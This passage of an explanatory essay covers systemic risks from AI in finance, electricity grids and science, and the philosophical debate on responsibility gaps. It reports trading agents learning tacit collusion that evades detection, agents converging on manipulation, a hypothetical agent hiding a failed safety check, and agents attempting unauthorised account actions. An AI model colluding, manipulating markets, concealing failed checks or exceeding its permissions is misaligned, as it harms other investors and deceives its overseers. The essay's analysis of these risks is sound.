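In real markets, the profit can disappear because part of the effect fades and trading has other costs. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) notes that manipulation is often easy to find in a mathematical model of price impact but hard to identify from market data. The simulation with small investors makes the Committee's concern more plausible, but it had only one learning agent, and manipulating a price differs from learning to make a crisis worse.

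Whether such an objective would be misspecified or unfair depends on the firm. Managers who want only lawful profits would consider the objective misspecified if it led to manipulation. But a model might also amplify a shock lawfully, for example by selling an already cheap asset because it predicts that others will soon have to sell. The managers might be happy with that, and the people who lost money would have no say in the objective.

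### AI and the range of scientific topics

In research, a narrow result can arise without anyone choosing it. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. It scored 0.875 on a measure of agreement with human experts, where 1 is perfect.

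Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used AI were also expected to lead their first project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers had another model turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers and calculated the "knowledge extent" of each:

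KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the batch, so KE is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that many researchers work on the same popular topics with little interaction.

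The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that scientists now study 4.63% fewer topics than they did before AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole could have broadened over the same period.

The study also provides stronger evidence of an association than of a cause. Well-funded scientists with ambitious colleagues may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but this can't rule out every such difference, and they acknowledge that they can't fully identify the cause. The narrowing is also hard to attribute to AI. The researchers found that AI papers cluster where the data AI needs are plentiful. If scientists who already worked on those topics adopted AI, their papers would cluster there even though nobody had changed subject.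 Following scientists before and after they adopted AI, alongside similar scientists who never did, would provide stronger evidence.

A separate study, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), found the same pattern with a different measure. It analysed 227 million works and reported that in most fields, the share of work on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI. This is also an association, and the topic comparison uses raw percentages.

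Other results are more favourable to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) studied more than a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. AI papers tend to attract more citations anyway, which may account for part of the gap. Research could still be narrowing, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way while many address the same few problems. The effect may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar areas and only highly capable AI leads them to explore.

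Newer AI systems suggest ideas as well as analysing data, so someone has to decide what counts as a good idea. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists preferred ideas similar to their own. When deciding whether to adopt an idea, they gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty.

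A developer could reasonably use those preferences as an objective. Suppose hypothesis A scores 7 out of 9 for probability and 4 for novelty, while B scores 5 and 8. A wins by 21.5 to 20.5 with the scientists' weights, but B wins by 13 to 11 with equal weights. A system trained on the scientists' weights would give them what they say they want, but it might steer their field towards safe ideas.

Bao and colleagues also found that ideas in medicine eventually became less varied after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Other things changed in those years, so ChatGPT may not explain the decline. The study also isn't fully independent of the one in *Nature*, because James Evans of the University of Chicago worked on both.

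If AI does cause the narrowing, it is hard to say who should justify it. Each scientist has good reasons to use AI where data are plentiful, and none chose the combined result. Funders and journals come closest to setting an objective for science, because they decide which work to reward. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded a company in this field, told the biotechnology publication GEN that people should frame the objectives and interpret the results while AI carries out the experiments. That would keep scientists in charge of each project, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent narrowing. For most of the period that Hao and colleagues studied, there were no AI agents yet and scientists chose the topics themselves.

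## How separate systems can fail together

AI may be narrowing the range of research without anyone choosing this. Separate systems in finance and energy can also cause harm that no one intended, and do so faster and at greater expense. Each system may work as its owner intended and pass its own tests, but together they can crash a market or unbalance a grid.

### Correlated behaviour and its neighbours

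Correlated behaviour occurs when separate systems do the same thing at the same time because they share models, data, objectives or signals, even if they have no contact with each other. Collusion, contagion and the failure of a shared supplier can look similar from outside but have different causes and remedies.

| | What happens | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated behaviour | Systems react alike to something they share | Ten funds sell on the same signal | Different models or signals |
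| Collusion | Rivals hold back from competing because all of them profit from it | Market makers keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices | New competitors |
| Contagion | One firm's trouble harms another through a debt or a fall in prices | A fund fails and can't repay its bank | Weaker links between firms |
| Failure of a shared supplier | A service that many firms use stops working | The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disables computers at many firms | A second supplier |

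Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November 2026 the Bank cited outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. The Bank was also worried about contagion from the complicated borrowing that pays for AI data centres, and both problems can arise without an AI system making a decision.

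### Ten firms and one signal

Suppose ten firms each hold two million shares in the same company. At $50 a share, each holding is worth $100 million. Every million shares sold quickly lowers the price by 1%. Each firm's risk managers allow a loss of up to $5 million if the firm has to sell its whole holding within an hour. Selling two million shares would lower the price by 2%, so the firm would sell at an average of 1% below the starting price and lose $1 million, well within the limit.

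If all ten firms sell in the same hour, 20 million shares reach the market and the price falls by 20%, to $40. The average sale price is $45, so each firm loses $10 million, twice its limit. When n firms sell together, each loses n million dollars, so each exceeds its limit once six or more sell. The risk managers at each firm did their sums correctly but left out the other nine firms, whose holdings and plans they couldn't see.

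The danger doesn't show in a single firm's trading record either. Suppose ten firms each sell on 1% of trading days. If they choose their days independently, six or more will sell on the same day about once in five billion trading days. If they all follow one signal, all ten will sell together two or three times a year, though each firm's own record looks the same in both cases.

According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee accepts that agents could cause such harm even if each one worked as intended.

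Firms can share a signal without using AI, for instance if they all follow the same fixed rule to sell after a 5% loss. AI could make this overlap more common if many firms buy from a few suppliers. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, points to concentration among suppliers of AI models and of financial data, and argues that regulators haven't appreciated the risk. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

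A real price might not fall by 20%, because cheap shares attract buyers. Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes the decision in a crisis as a choice between running and staying. An AI system that predicts a shock will be minor will stay and may buy, which calms the market. If it predicts a crisis, it will try to sell before everyone else, since the first seller gets the best price. He thinks AI could shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. The choice depends heavily on what each system predicts the others will do. Researchers have begun to test this with simulated investors.

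### A simulated run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents act as investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decided independently whether to redeem its shares (take its money out) or stay invested. Their article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, appeared in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, but the views are their own.

Economic theory gives a benchmark with two cut-offs for economic conditions. Below the lower one, the fund fails whatever the investors do, so they should redeem. Above the upper one, the fund could survive even if everyone redeemed, so nobody should. Between the two, the right choice depends on the other investors. Suppose redeeming pays a guaranteed $100, while staying pays $120 if the fund survives and nothing if it fails. An investor should stay if they expect the others to stay, and redeem if they expect the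 others to redeem. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it.

One group of agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth and updates it after trying the action:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent received and α is the weight it gives to the latest result. These agents all redeemed, even when conditions were strong and they had no reason to. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

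The payoffs above can show how this happens. Suppose the fund survives nine times out of ten, so staying is worth $108 on average and is the better choice. An agent with α = 0.2 has learned this value correctly. One failure cuts its estimate to $86.40, below the $100 from redeeming, so it starts to redeem. It learns nothing about staying while it redeems, so the low estimate persists. To raise the estimate above $100 again, it would need to stay three more times and be paid each time, which may take a long time if it only occasionally tries the action it rates lower.

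The other agents were language models, which based their decisions on their prompt and training. They never redeemed when conditions were strong. Between the cut-offs, some redeemed and others stayed, although they were identical and had the same instructions. The researchers used another language model to read the agents' written reasoning and found that they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The prompt gave them no reason to prefer one belief over another. As conditions improved, more of them expected the others to stay, and redemptions fell.

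Giving each language-model agent its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy made the agents' beliefs more similar and led them to take the same action. The Q-learning agents didn't respond to this information. Anand and colleagues present giving agents such information as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour, but making agents agree is more dangerous if the action they share is to redeem.

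These results complicate the argument that a shared model leads to shared behaviour. Copies of the same language model disagreed, while Q-learning agents that each learned from their own experience ended up doing the same thing. The agents' behaviour depended as much on what they had learned, and how, as on whether they were identical.

The experiment is better evidence that such a run is possible than that one is likely. Its agents could only redeem or stay, while real investors can sell part of a holding and managers can sometimes suspend redemptions. Q-learning is also much simpler than many modern trading systems. A firm would probably notice in testing if its program always left sound funds, because the program would keep missing out on returns. A language model's written reasoning also may not reveal what determined its choice.

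Anand and colleagues argue that their framework also applies to bank runs and attacks on currencies, where investors must similarly guess what others will do. To show why this matters, they cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States. That figure probably includes programs that follow fixed rules.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

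In other simulations, agents have coordinated to their own benefit. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their simulated market, several Q-learning traders have private information about an asset's value and choose how much to trade. The traders can't communicate and haven't been told to cooperate.

A simplified example shows why traders might want to hold back together. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 3,000 shares, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. If one buys 4,000 instead, it makes $20,000 and the other makes $15,000. If both buy 4,000, each makes only $16,000. Both are therefore better off if they hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Holding back harms other investors, because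 the price rises by $6 instead of $8 and so reflects less of what the traders know.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two mechanisms by which the programs learned to hold back and earned more than they would have in competition.

The mechanism called "artificial intelligence" relies on punishment. Each program learns to monitor the price. If the price moves more than it would if every program were limiting its trades, the program trades aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profits. This threat makes it unprofitable for any program to stop limiting its trades. The mechanism works only if programs can detect a rival's aggressive trading from the price, so it fails when random trading by others hides the rival's trades or when prices already reflect nearly all available information.

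The other mechanism is called "artificial stupidity". A large order can lose a lot of money when random trading happens to move the price the wrong way. After such a loss, a program lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and seldom tries them again, even if they would have been profitable on average. When all the programs learn this way, they all trade cautiously and profits stay high without any punishment. This can happen in the noisy or efficient markets where punishment fails.

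The second mechanism closely resembles the hot stove effect, because in both cases programs abandon a good option after bad luck and don't learn that they were wrong. Anand and colleagues stress that the outcomes are opposite, since the colluding traders all gain while the fund's investors all lose. The same kind of learning error could therefore enrich traders in one market and cause a run in another.

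Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo also found that Q-learning market makers charged more than the competitive price, though the extra charge shrank as more of them competed. The main objection comes from a dispute over earlier work on shop prices. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the Q-learning algorithm in that work in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The algorithm needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn its behaviour against a rival learning in the same way, and real competitors would change their strategies long before then.

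This criticism also applies, at least in part, to the simulated traders. A firm could train its program quickly in a simulator, but the program would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals and might not cooperate with real ones. Hall, of the Financial Policy Committee, nevertheless warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, according to a report of Hall's speech. Barr warned in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated manipulation and fuel bubbles and crashes, according to Fitzgerald (2025), *Top Fed official says AI's short-term potential is overhyped*.

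### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading contributed to a market crash long before language-model agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their account that September. Markets were already nervous about European government debt when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

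High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought many of these contracts, then tried to sell them and ended up passing them among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The investor's program treated this trading as real demand. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a target of 9% of volume rises from 900 contracts a minute to 1,800, even if no new buyers have arrived.

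The crash then spread to individual shares, where it is easier to see how systems acted alike. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price move. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused or withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' recent values, including some at a cent a share. By then, an automatic five-second halt in the futures market had given buyers there time to return.

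The cause is still in dispute. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the investor's contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's volume and that the investor sold more than half of them as prices recovered. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This suggests that their programs made matters worse in those conditions while working as usual.

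In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded from detailed market data that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They attributed the crash to market conditions combined with the large sell order, an explanation close to the regulators'.

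All these accounts are consistent with an interaction that no single firm designed. The programs involved were mostly simple by current standards, so the case shows that speed and similar precautions are enough to cause trouble. It doesn't show whether systems that learn would have done better or worse.

### The warnings of 2026

Central bankers' warnings became more specific over the following year, but their assessment of current use hardly changed. On 15 October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to the reporter Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He mentioned herding as a risk to watch. In April 2026, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was using simulations to study risks including herding, according to Insurance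 Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, gave a fuller warning on 30 June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She argued that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded to the same prompts or triggers in similar ways, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. She also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that regulators would need to observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system, which they can't do by checking only how well each firm uses its models.

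In November, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Barr followed on 16 November with similar warnings about trading and a newer one, that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he worried even about legitimate agents, because they could act too fast for traditional safeguards.

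A bank run normally needs people to hear bad news, decide to act and move their money. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) summarises Barr's argument that an AI agent could move deposits within minutes in response to a better interest rate or a sign of market trouble.

Suppose a bank has £10 billion in deposits and can pay out £1.5 billion immediately. Customers have given AI agents control of £2 billion of those deposits, with instructions to move the money whenever another bank pays half a percentage point more. If the agents switch at different times over a month, about £67 million leaves each day, and the bank can raise its own rate or borrow. If they all check rates at nine o'clock on the same morning, the bank is £500 million short a few minutes later. It may have to sell bonds at a loss, which gives its other customers a reason to worry, so a run could start even though no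 one had initially lost confidence in the bank.

Banks rely on their customers' inertia, and AI agents would remove much of it. Runs are already fast without agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. Agents would shorten a run from hours to minutes, which matters if officials need an evening or a weekend to arrange a rescue. Agents could also make runs less likely, for instance by spreading a customer's savings across banks so that deposit insurance covers each balance.

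So far the bank run is a hypothesis, since agents control little money. According to 信報財經新聞, Barr reported that large banks had detected agents attempting unauthorised actions in retail accounts, but that is a security problem and doesn't show that agents move deposits together. The Federal Reserve's survey found that 87% of its contacts considered AI a salient risk to the financial system. Their reasons included cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' share prices, so the figure doesn't measure concern about agents.

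### Cars, batteries and data centres

On an electricity network, programs can behave in correlated ways when each treats the price as unaffected by its own demand. That assumption is accurate for one electric car but wrong for 100,000 cars with the same software. Suppose the night-time price is $20 per MWh and rises by $1 for every 10 MW of extra demand. Each car charges if the latest price is below $40. All 100,000 cars start at once, adding 700 MW and pushing the price to $90. Five minutes later, the software reads the new price and stops charging every car. The price returns to $20, and they all start again.

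Charging 200 MW of cars would have brought the price to exactly $40. Better forecasting won't produce that result if every program makes the same forecast and ignores how the others will respond to it. A simple remedy is to make the devices act at slightly different times. For this reason, regulations in Great Britain require new home chargers to have a random delay of up to ten minutes by default.

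Automatic disconnection can cause a similar problem. Germany once required many solar installations to switch off if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. This made sense when there were few of them, but as their number grew, one disturbance could remove many gigawatts of supply at once, more than the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts that the continental European grid is designed to withstand. From 2012, Germany had owners change the settings on hundreds of thousands of installations.

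The best-known recent case involved demand rather than supply. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Automatic attempts to restore the line led to six short circuits within 82 seconds, each of which briefly lowered the voltage. The grid's protective equipment worked as designed.

The data centres' equipment also worked as intended. Computers are sensitive to dips in voltage, so the sites had backup power supplies. According to a NERC review, some of this equipment counted the dips and switched fully to backup power after three within a minute. It then stayed on backup until someone reconnected the site by hand. The grid quickly lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

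Losing demand unbalances a grid just as losing a power plant does. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage down. They kept the grid stable, but planners had mostly worried about suddenly losing power plants, rather than so many large customers at once.

The automation that protected equipment in the Virginia event followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Each owner had good reason to protect its computers, and its settings would have been harmless if only one site had used them. AI could make this kind of event harder to predict if it replaced known settings with learned ones, or easier to avoid if it made different sites respond differently. There is not yet a well-documented case of either effect involving batteries or cars controlled by AI.

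### The same error in many laboratories

In research, several laboratories can make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another, much as ten firms can all sell at once. If three laboratories each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If their errors all come from a shared model that is wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong one time in ten. A reader who sees three matching results can't tell which case applies without knowing what the laboratories shared.

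Older software has already spread errors in this way. Microsoft Excel automatically converts some gene names into dates, so that SEPT2 becomes 2 September. In 2016 Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta checked genetics papers that came with Excel gene lists and found such errors in about a fifth of them. The affected researchers had worked separately, but Excel made the same substitution for all of them.

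Language models also tend to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A laboratory that checks one model's answer with another therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

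These were test questions, not experiments. The closest evidence from AI-driven laboratories involves disordered crystals. Both the source of the A-Lab's targets and Microsoft's MatterGen represented such crystals as new ordered compounds. These two similar mistakes suggest that limits in shared data can carry over from one project to the next, but they don't show how often this happens. Nobody appears to have measured how many published results repeat an error from the same AI model.

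Unlike traders and grid operators, laboratories usually have time to check a result with a different method before anyone relies on it. Another laboratory running the A-Lab's automated analysis on the same X-ray patterns would probably have reached the same conclusions, but the chemists who examined the patterns independently did not.

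## When nobody can be made to answer: the accountability gap

If ten firms follow the same signal and crash a share price, investors lose money and will want someone to answer for it, even though each firm kept to its own limits. An accountability gap exists when a system causes harm and nobody can properly make any person or organisation answer for it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether AI creates such gaps, partly because they mean different things by "answer".

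### Blame, payment, explanation and sanction

Suppose an AI system at a utility mistakenly disconnects a line and a town loses power. The residents could ask four questions.

| | Question after the blackout | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Does anyone deserve blame? | What people knew, intended and could control |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay or face a penalty? | The law, which sometimes requires no fault |
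| Duty to explain | Who has to say what happened and why? | Someone's right to ask, and records good enough to give an answer |
| Power to sanction | Who can impose a consequence, and on whom? | Authority over someone who has something to lose |

Legal liability and moral blame can differ. A utility may owe compensation although none of its staff did anything wrong, and an engineer may deserve blame for a shortcut that no law forbids. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about accountability in non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of it. The paper also describes a distinction made by the political scientist Jonathan Fox. An institution that only publishes information is transparent in a weak sense. If outsiders can also demand explanations, it has soft accountability. Full accountability requires a power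 to punish or to compensate.

AI makes sanctions harder to use. An engineer who hides a failed safety check risks her career, and she knows this before she acts. If an AI agent hides the check, people can retrain it or switch it off, but it had no career to protect when it acted. DeBardeleben points out that the consequences therefore fall on the people and organisations around it. He accepts that holding the firm liable gives the firm a reason to be careful. However, liability affects the agent only if the firm responds by putting controls in place before the agent acts.

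### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that a gap exists is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which uses lifts and robot dogs as examples of learning machines. The paper starts with machines that don't learn. An operator knows from the manual what such a machine will do, which gives her control over it and therefore responsibility. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with a radio delay of 20 minutes, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

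Matthias then imagines a rover that learns for itself which ground is easy to cross. It stores an image of each stretch of terrain with a note of how difficult it was, and it uses these records to choose a route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

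1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The operator of a learning machine lacks this control and foresight, and so do its programmer and manufacturer.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm the machine does.

Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he moves quickly from the claim that nobody deserves blame to the claim that nobody can be liable.

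Matthias's case for the second premise is partly technical. People can read and correct the rules in an older expert system, but a neural network spreads what it has learned across its connections, so they have to judge it by testing its behaviour. Reinforcement learning can also continue after a system is installed. For example, a lift that adapts to a week-long conference on the 34th floor has to try things out, and some of its attempts will fail. Matthias sees these errors as a necessary part of learning, not merely a defect in the product.

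Many current systems don't fit this description, because developers fix the model's settings before anyone uses it. These systems can still be hard to predict, since nobody can test every situation in which they will be used. Complexity therefore supports the second premise better than learning alone does.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one kind of gap. They distinguish four:

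- A culpability gap: something goes wrong that people ought to have avoided, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is a crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap: people can't explain their own actions to one another, like a doctor who can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap: citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor built the system that shaped its decision.
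- An active responsibility gap: the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it. An engineer who thinks only about technical benefits is an example.

The first three gaps appear when someone looks back at a decision, while the fourth exists before anything has gone wrong. All four can arise without machine learning. Large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm for which no single employee was clearly to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI adds participants and makes some steps opaque.

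Closing one gap may leave another open. If a utility's insurer pays every household after a blackout, the residents may still not know why the power failed. A system that explains its recommendations would help, but it wouldn't motivate a manager who never reads the explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject purely technical and purely legal solutions. They favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and the people in it can control it.

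### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard, who argued in 2021 that technology creates no such gap, rejects the first premise because he thinks it rests on too narrow an idea of responsibility. People also hold one another responsible by asking for reasons or insisting on better behaviour in future, and they can do much of this without showing that anyone controlled the outcome. After the blackout, the town can question the utility, and engineers can correct the system. A defender of Matthias would say that deserved blame is still missing. That may be true, but it is a smaller loss than having nobody to answer at all.

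*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) is also relevant to the first premise, because it attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges the pessimists in two ways. He asks them to say more precisely when gaps occur, which challenges the second premise. He also asks why a gap would be bad, which questions the argument's importance but not its soundness. Societies already live with harm that is nobody's fault, such as the loss of the first Mars rover. If an AI system causes one blackout a year where human operators used to cause three, and the utility compensates everyone affected, having nobody to blame seems a minor drawback.

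Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already argued that a gap would be bad because people who can escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and because victims become less likely to receive compensation. Liability can address both concerns without blame. A utility that has to pay for every blackout has a reason to prevent blackouts even if it never does anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people will have no proper target for their resentment and may look for a scapegoat. Money is less likely to solve that problem.

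The strongest objection to Matthias's argument is that a firm has control when it decides to deploy a system. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but he had control when he decided to drink before driving. Similarly, a firm that puts an unpredictable system in charge of something dangerous does so deliberately, and it can foresee the kind of accident that could result, though it may not foresee the particular one. The firm therefore had control and foresight at an earlier time, which contradicts the second premise.

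The objection holds whenever deployment was careless, which probably covers many real cases. It fails if the firm tested the system properly, limited what it could do and had good reason to think it safer than the alternative, because deploying it was then the right decision even if an unlucky accident followed. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about the law, where responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. Matthias's gap in blame is therefore real but narrow. It covers only accidents that follow reasonable decisions, and Königs's question of what is so bad about the gap is strongest in these cases.

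Writing about opaque medical AI, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) accept that accountability gaps exist and cause serious moral problems. To deal with the gaps that remain, they propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they aren't strictly to blame for. A hospital could do this before it starts using a system. But the people with the most to lose from this are the least likely to volunteer.

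### When one firm has the knowledge and another has the control

Even a careful firm may not know enough to judge whether deployment is reasonable. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's limitations but not how others will use it. An integrator may then adapt the model to a particular task. The firm that finally uses it, the deployer, understands the task but may be unaware of weaknesses that the others discovered. (Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer" and the firm at the end the "user".)

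This can cause harm even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. The grid operator in the earlier example holds 50 MW of reserve, which is normally too small only about 2.3% of the time. The developer of its forecasting model knows that the model's errors are three times as large on extremely cold days, which were rare in the training data. On those days, the chance that the reserve is too small rises to about 25%. The developer doesn't know how much reserve the operator holds, and the operator doesn't know about the larger errors. Either could have prevented a shortage with the other's information.

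Reed and colleagues give three reasons why such knowledge fails to reach the deployer. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several components work together. These reasons excuse the deployer to different degrees. A grid operator that never asks about cold weather has chosen not to know. If it asks and the developer refuses to answer, the operator can still buy another model or hold more reserve. But if the problem comes from an interaction that nobody has tested, there may be no one to ask.

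Some proposals would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible but give its suppliers a share of the responsibility based on how much they contributed to the risk, what they knew and how able they were to prevent harm. This fits the cold-weather example better than holding one party wholly responsible. But after an accident, each firm has a reason to argue that the others knew more.

### Blame for the nearest person

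When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

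One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close it. The operators reduced the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. They received much of the early blame, although a presidential commission also found serious faults in the equipment, training and procedures.

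An operator in a crumple zone can still deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had given her the tedious job of watching a car that rarely required her to intervene.

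A crumple zone is almost the reverse of the gap that Matthias describes, since someone does answer for the harm, but it is the wrong person or only one of several. It can also hide a gap, because an organisation that has dismissed an operator may stop asking who chose the system.

### Two trading agents that fix prices

Suppose two firms each tell a trading agent to maximise profit. The agents never communicate, but both learn to limit their orders, as in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Each firm makes $18,000 on a trade that would have earned it $16,000 if the agents had competed. Other investors get a less accurate price, and nobody at either firm intended this.

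The managers' best excuse is that each controlled only one agent and the harm required two. They could once also have said that they couldn't foresee the collusion, but that excuse is much weaker now that researchers have documented it and central bankers have warned about it. A firm is at fault if it deploys such an agent without testing for collusion, even though it can test only against imitations of its rivals.

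Investigators may be able to explain the small orders if the firms have kept copies of their agents. They could put both agents in a simulator, make one trade aggressively and watch how the other responds. If it retaliates, the threat of retaliation was keeping the orders small. If it doesn't, the agents may have learned from bad luck to avoid large orders, which looks much less like a conspiracy.

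A regulator with the necessary powers could recover the extra $2,000 from each firm without showing that anyone deserved blame, although whether the law counts the agents' behaviour as an agreement is a separate question. There may therefore be a gap in culpability here, but any gap in sanctions is avoidable. The risk of a crumple zone is that each firm dismisses the trader who was on duty and continues to use the agent.

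### An operator who follows a wrong recommendation

Two lines supply a town, and each can carry 500 MW. At two o'clock each carries 200 MW, so engineers could safely disconnect one for repair. By four o'clock each carries 300 MW. An AI tool that still uses the earlier readings recommends disconnecting a line, and the operator follows the recommendation. The other line then has to carry 600 MW, so its protective equipment disconnects it and the town loses power.

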